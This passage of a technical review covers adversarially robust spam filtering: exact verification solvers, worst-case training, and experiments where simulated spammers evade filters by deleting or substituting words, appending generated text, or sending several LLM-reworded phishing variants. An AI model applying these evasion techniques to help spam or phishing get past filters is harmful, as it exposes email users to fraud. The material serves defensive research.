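If the bound isn't good enough, an exact solver can divide the problem into cases. In the two-neuron network, h₁ always equals t, so the cases depend only on whether h₂ is active. When t is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is 1 + t, which is at least 1. When t is between 1 and 2, h₂ is t − 1 and the score is 4 − 2t, which is at least 0. The score is linear in each case, so the solver finds the exact minimum, 0. But with n undecided neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases.

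Katz and colleagues' solver postpones this splitting. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting neurons temporarily violate their formula, then repairing them one at a time, and it splits a neuron into cases only if repeated repairs fail. The solver proved several properties of 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, so splitting every neuron could have produced about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. But the networks had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, while a spam filter may have hundreds of thousands of features.

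Solvers have improved since then, and many now combine bounds with splitting, but their worst-case running time is still exponential. VNN-COMP, an international competition for these solvers, held its sixth edition in 2025.

For tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program with a yes/no variable for each test and another variable for each leaf. Inequalities keep the answers consistent, so that a count below 2 is also below 5. The program finds the smallest change that evades the filter, and it ran in acceptable time for common models on handwritten-digit recognition. On that task, tree ensembles were easier to evade than any other model tested, including a neural network. They then used a faster, approximate search to generate more than 11 million altered digits and trained the trees on those as well, which made the trees much harder to evade without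 reducing their accuracy.

Awasthi and colleagues compared their semidefinite program with the usual gradient search on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, also trained on handwritten digits. The gradient search failed to evade the network on 800 of the test images, and the semidefinite program succeeded on 244 of those. It took about 200 seconds per attempt on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a training loop that has to search thousands of messages in every round. The network had been trained to withstand the gradient search, so the 244 successes also show that an approximate search is an unreliable way to judge a network.

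### Duality without convexity

Another response, by Robey and colleagues, replaces the search for the worst version of a spam with a search over probability distributions on its versions. The highest average loss under any distribution equals the highest loss of any single version, because a distribution can put all its weight on that version. If the four versions of a spam have losses of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the distribution with the highest average loss always picks the last one and averages 2. The average is linear in the distribution even if the network is highly non-linear, which helps in applying duality theory even though the training problem isn't convex.

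In practice, the training program then samples altered messages from a distribution that favours high losses, instead of following the gradient to a single message. This makes it less likely to get stuck at one bad starting point, but checking is still hard. If only a tiny fraction of the messages in the region get past the filter, a program that can't find them can't sample them either.

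## What tests on spam data found

Researchers ran the main experiments with worst-case spam filters between 2006 and 2018. These experiments differ most in how they treated the test messages. One used unaltered messages, while in others a simulated spammer read the filter's weights and picked the most damaging changes.

### New mail but no attacker

Teo and colleagues used email from the 2006 ECML Discovery Challenge, a data-mining competition. They chose each method's settings on separate emails, then trained on 4,000 emails and tested on three sets of 2,500.

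| Training loss | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% | 83.63% |
| Worst deletion of up to 14 words | 81.73% | 87.79% |
| Worst scaling of up to 10 word counts, by factors from 0.5 to 8 | 83.71% | 89.14% |

AUC is the probability that a filter gives a random spam email a higher score than a random legitimate one. On the 7,500 test emails, the ordinary filter made about 1,890 mistakes, the deletion filter 1,370 and the scaling filter 1,220. A statistical test on the emails that the filters classified differently gave a p-value below 10⁻³², so chance doesn't explain the difference.

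The paper doesn't describe how the test mail differed from the training mail. The ordinary filter's low accuracy suggests that they differed a lot, since SVMs usually do better when the training and test mail come from the same source. But nobody rewrote the test emails to get past these filters. The result is evidence that worst-case training helps when mail changes, probably because the filter relies less on a few words that later mail may lack. It provides little evidence about how the filter would perform against a spammer who studies it before choosing his words.

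It is also not quite a test of the conservative labelling rule, because the training method assumed that ham could change as well as spam. Teo and colleagues report no false positive rate. The higher AUC means the filter ranked messages better overall, but a working filter needs a threshold that blocks very little ham, and AUC doesn't measure how well the filter performs at that threshold.

### Deleting words at random

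Globerson and Roweis used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 features. About 40% of each collection was spam. They trained on only 50 emails at a time and deleted up to 50 features from each test email, whether it was spam or legitimate.

On Spambase, the worst-case filter made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even with no deletions. The paper suggests that the data may have changed over time, or that the SVM fitted its few training examples too closely. On the mailbox data, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters had an error rate of about 40%, which is what a filter gets by classifying everything as ham.

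The test was easier on the filter than a real attack would be. The deletions were apparently random, as they were in the paper's experiments on handwritten digits. Deleting 20 of 185 features at random removes any particular feature only 11% of the time, whereas a spammer who knows which word marks his email as spam will always delete it. Globerson and Roweis also chose K, the number of deletions to train against, using held-out emails with the same number of deletions as the test emails, but a designer doesn't normally know the strength of an attack in advance. The paper gives total error rates but not false positive rates.

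### Deleting the words a filter relies on

Dekel and colleagues tested a stronger attacker on Spambase. For each email, the attacker ranks the features by how much they help the filter classify it correctly, relative to the value the designer assigned to each feature. He then deletes features in that order until he reaches his limit. In a second version of the test, he replaces them with random noise.

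On Spambase, both of the paper's algorithms made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM but no fewer than Globerson and Roweis's method. On handwritten digits, they did better than the SVM and Globerson and Roweis's method. Dekel and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a classifier can spread its weight over many of them and lose little when some disappear. Spambase has only 57 features, so a filter has less redundancy to use.

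The worst-case filter can make far fewer errors than an ordinary SVM when the SVM relies on too few features. Dekel and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples, which had 20 features that could predict the label at most 80% of the time and two that always equalled the label. When they deleted one of these two, neither filter made any errors. When they deleted both, the SVM's error rate rose to 47.7%, hardly better than guessing, while the worst-case filter's rose to 22%, close to the best possible. The gains on real spam were smaller, presumably because no word identifies spam as reliably as those two features identified the label.

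This attacker altered ham too, deleting the words that marked it as legitimate. The error rates therefore include mistakes on ham that a spammer couldn't cause, and the paper doesn't report false positives separately. Dekel and colleagues expect a robust filter to last longer before spammers force the designer to replace it. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it because their attacker doesn't adapt over time.

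### Moving spam towards ham

Zhou and colleagues altered only the spam in the test set, moving each message's features a fraction f of the way towards those of a randomly chosen ham message. They deliberately used an attack that didn't match the ones assumed in training. They trained the filters on about 230 Spambase emails and averaged the results over ten runs.

The table gives accuracy for an ordinary SVM and for the restrained model, where a smaller C_δ means the designer assumes a stronger spammer.

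| Filter | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 88.4% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% | 59.1% |
| C_δ = 0.9 | 87.4% | 82.1% | 76.6% | 72.0% | 57.9% |
| C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% | 58.6% |
| C_δ = 0.1 | 83.6% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

The middle setting seems a good compromise. It loses one percentage point when there is no attack and gains almost 12 at f = 0.7. The most pessimistic setting loses about five points when there is no attack and gains only one more than the middle setting at f = 0.7. With a moderate setting, the free-range model did about as well as the restrained one on this dataset.

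The second dataset contained 350,000 web pages, some of them web spam. Under a medium attack (f = 0.5), the restrained model raised accuracy from 65.9% to 77.2% at C_ξ = 0.5, where a larger C_ξ represents a stronger assumed spammer. With no attack, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.5% at the same setting and to 82.2% at C_ξ = 0.9, although they also write that the restrained model suffers no loss on this data when there is no attack.

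They don't report false positives, but the column for f = 1 makes a rough estimate possible. At f = 1, each altered spam is an exact copy of some ham message. A filter that blocks a share p of ham will therefore also block about a share p of the altered spam. If a share s of all messages is spam, its accuracy is

(1 − s)(1 − p) + sp.

In Spambase, s is 0.394, so the accuracy is 0.606 − 0.212p. The ordinary SVM's accuracy of 59.1% implies that it blocked about 7% of ham, and a second set of runs, with an accuracy of 58.6%, implies 9%. The estimate for the most pessimistic filter in the table is only 4%. That filter lost accuracy on unaltered mail because it missed more spam. By the same arithmetic, it caught about 65%, compared with 81% for the SVM.

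On web spam, by contrast, the two most pessimistic free-range filters apparently blocked every legitimate page. Their accuracy was 60.6% at every attack strength, which suggests that they gave every page the same label. That label must have been "spam", because the ordinary SVM's accuracy fell to 42.8% at f = 1, which is only possible for a reasonably accurate filter if most of the pages are spam.

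With s = 0.606, the estimated share of legitimate pages blocked is 16% for the ordinary SVM, 28% for the restrained model at C_ξ = 0.5 and 40% at C_ξ = 0.9. A filter can therefore be 82.2% accurate on unaltered pages and still block too many legitimate pages to be practical.

The difference probably comes from how common spam is in each dataset. When the assumed spam regions overlap with ham, training has to accept errors on one class, and the total loss is usually smaller if they fall on the rarer one, which is spam in Spambase and legitimate pages in the web data. A designer could counter this by giving mistakes on ham more weight. Zhou and colleagues leave such cost-sensitive training to future work.

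The attack also does not depend on the filter's weights. It moves every feature by the same fraction, including features that do not affect the score. A spammer who knew the weights could lower the filter's accuracy further with smaller changes, so the accuracies at f = 0.3 to 0.7 are not worst cases.

### Substituting words on a budget

The spammer simulated by Li and Vorobeychik knows the filter and looks for the smallest change to his message that will get it through. If that change exceeds a set limit, he sends the original. He can replace a word with another from the same group, and in one set of tests the groups contained words that differed by at most two, three or four letters. The simulation alters only spam messages. The data came from Spambase, Ling-Spam and the Enron corpus.

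Their exact training method significantly outperformed an ordinary SVM, two versions of an earlier game-theoretic method, and an SVM that penalises the largest weight. The last comparison is the most informative because, by the theorem of Xu and colleagues, that penalty already protects against a limited total amount of ℓ1 change across the training set. Modelling each spammer's decision separately therefore gave a benefit that the penalty didn't. None of the four baselines trains against the worst case in each spam's own region, so the comparison doesn't show whether that approach is better or worse than modelling spammers' decisions.

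To keep the exact method manageable, the designer has to sort the spam into 100 clusters and treat each cluster's average as one spammer. Retraining on the spammer's altered messages scales much better and performed nearly as well. It also performed well in tests where the spammer behaved differently from the one assumed in training.

### How much text a spammer has to add

These tests all used an attack size set in advance. A designer also needs to know how much a spammer has to change to get through, because a region smaller than that offers little protection. *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (Burago and Lowd, 2015) measured this for a filter that works with characters instead of word counts.

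The filter learns one model of ham and one of spam. Each model predicts every character from the few before it, and the filter chooses the label whose model predicts the message better. Such filters seemed harder to evade than linear ones because the effect of an added word depends on the text around it. Burago and Lowd trained their filter on 3,627 emails from the public SpamAssassin collection and tested it on 2,419 more. Before any attack, it blocked 13 of 1,658 ham messages (0.8%) and missed 36 of 761 spam messages (4.7%). The attack changes only spam, so it doesn't affect the false positive rate.

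The simulated spammer has a sample of ham and spam similar to the training data. He tries appending each sample message to his spam and notes which ones get it past the filter. He then builds a text generator that favours character sequences more common in the successful additions than in the unsuccessful ones. The generator adds random text to the end of a spam until the message passes. The added text is mostly nonsense, but the sales pitch above it is unchanged.

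This worked on every spam that the filter had caught. In Burago and Lowd's detailed results, the spams needed a mean of 11% more text and a median of 8% for the main version of the filter, which looks at three preceding characters. Their summary gives 11% as the median. Five per cent of the spams needed at least a third more text. Looking at more characters didn't help the filter, since the median was 7% with ten.

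Text that merely imitated ham was much less efficient and lengthened the median spam by 70%. Much of what appears in ham also appears in spam, so adding it does little to change how the filter classifies a message.

For a 200-word email, 8% is 16 words and 11% is 22, close to the median of 10 or 23 word changes that was enough in Lowd and Meek's earlier attacks on linear filters. The filters that Teo and colleagues trained don't cover additions of this kind.

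Requiring a linear filter to catch every version of a spam message with up to 22 added words would severely restrict its weights. Suppose the filter scores the original spam 7 and must score every version at least 1. No word can then have a weight below −6/22, or about −0.27, whereas a limit of three added words would allow weights as low as −2. Under the 22-word limit, a word such as "meeting" would lose most of its value as evidence of ham.

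These figures come from a filter with no defence against added text. If a designer trains a new filter to withstand 11% more text, the spammer can add 20% or 70%, because readers can ignore whatever follows the advertisement. But the generator stopped adding text as soon as the message passed, and a spammer who can't check whether a message passes would have to add extra text to be safe.

### Making variants look the same to the filter

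A designer can handle some changes before training by choosing features that they don't affect. For example, a program can replace the "1" in "V1agra" and the "!" in "V!agra" with an "i" before it counts words. In the toy example, both spellings then produce the vector (1, 2, 0) instead of (0, 2, 0). Because all the spelling variants share one feature vector, they add only one constraint, and any type of filter gives them the same score.

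This adds no false positives unless the program also merges a legitimate word with a spam word. Looser matching makes that more likely, as the example of "diagram" shows.

Google's RETVec, a text encoder that the company has used in Gmail, learns to represent a word and its character-level variants by similar vectors, so it doesn't need a list of replacements. Because the vectors are not identical, some of the worst-case problem remains. If every variant lies within a distance ρ of the original and a linear filter uses these vectors, a misspelling can lower the score by at most ρ‖w‖. This is the formula for a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, and a good encoder makes ρ small. But training on many misspellings doesn't prove that every possible misspelling stays within ρ, and a neural-network filter has no such simple formula for the drop in its score.

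Matching misspelled words also does not counter appended text or rewording, and language models have made rewording easy. The earlier phishing results showed that detectors' performance on reworded text varies widely.

Even XGBoost's 87.8% detection rate on phishing written by DeepSeek is an average across emails, and a spammer can generate several versions of an email and send one that passes. If each version had an independent 12.2% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass 93% of the time. Versions of the same message resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be well above 12.2% unless the detector almost always gave them all the same label.
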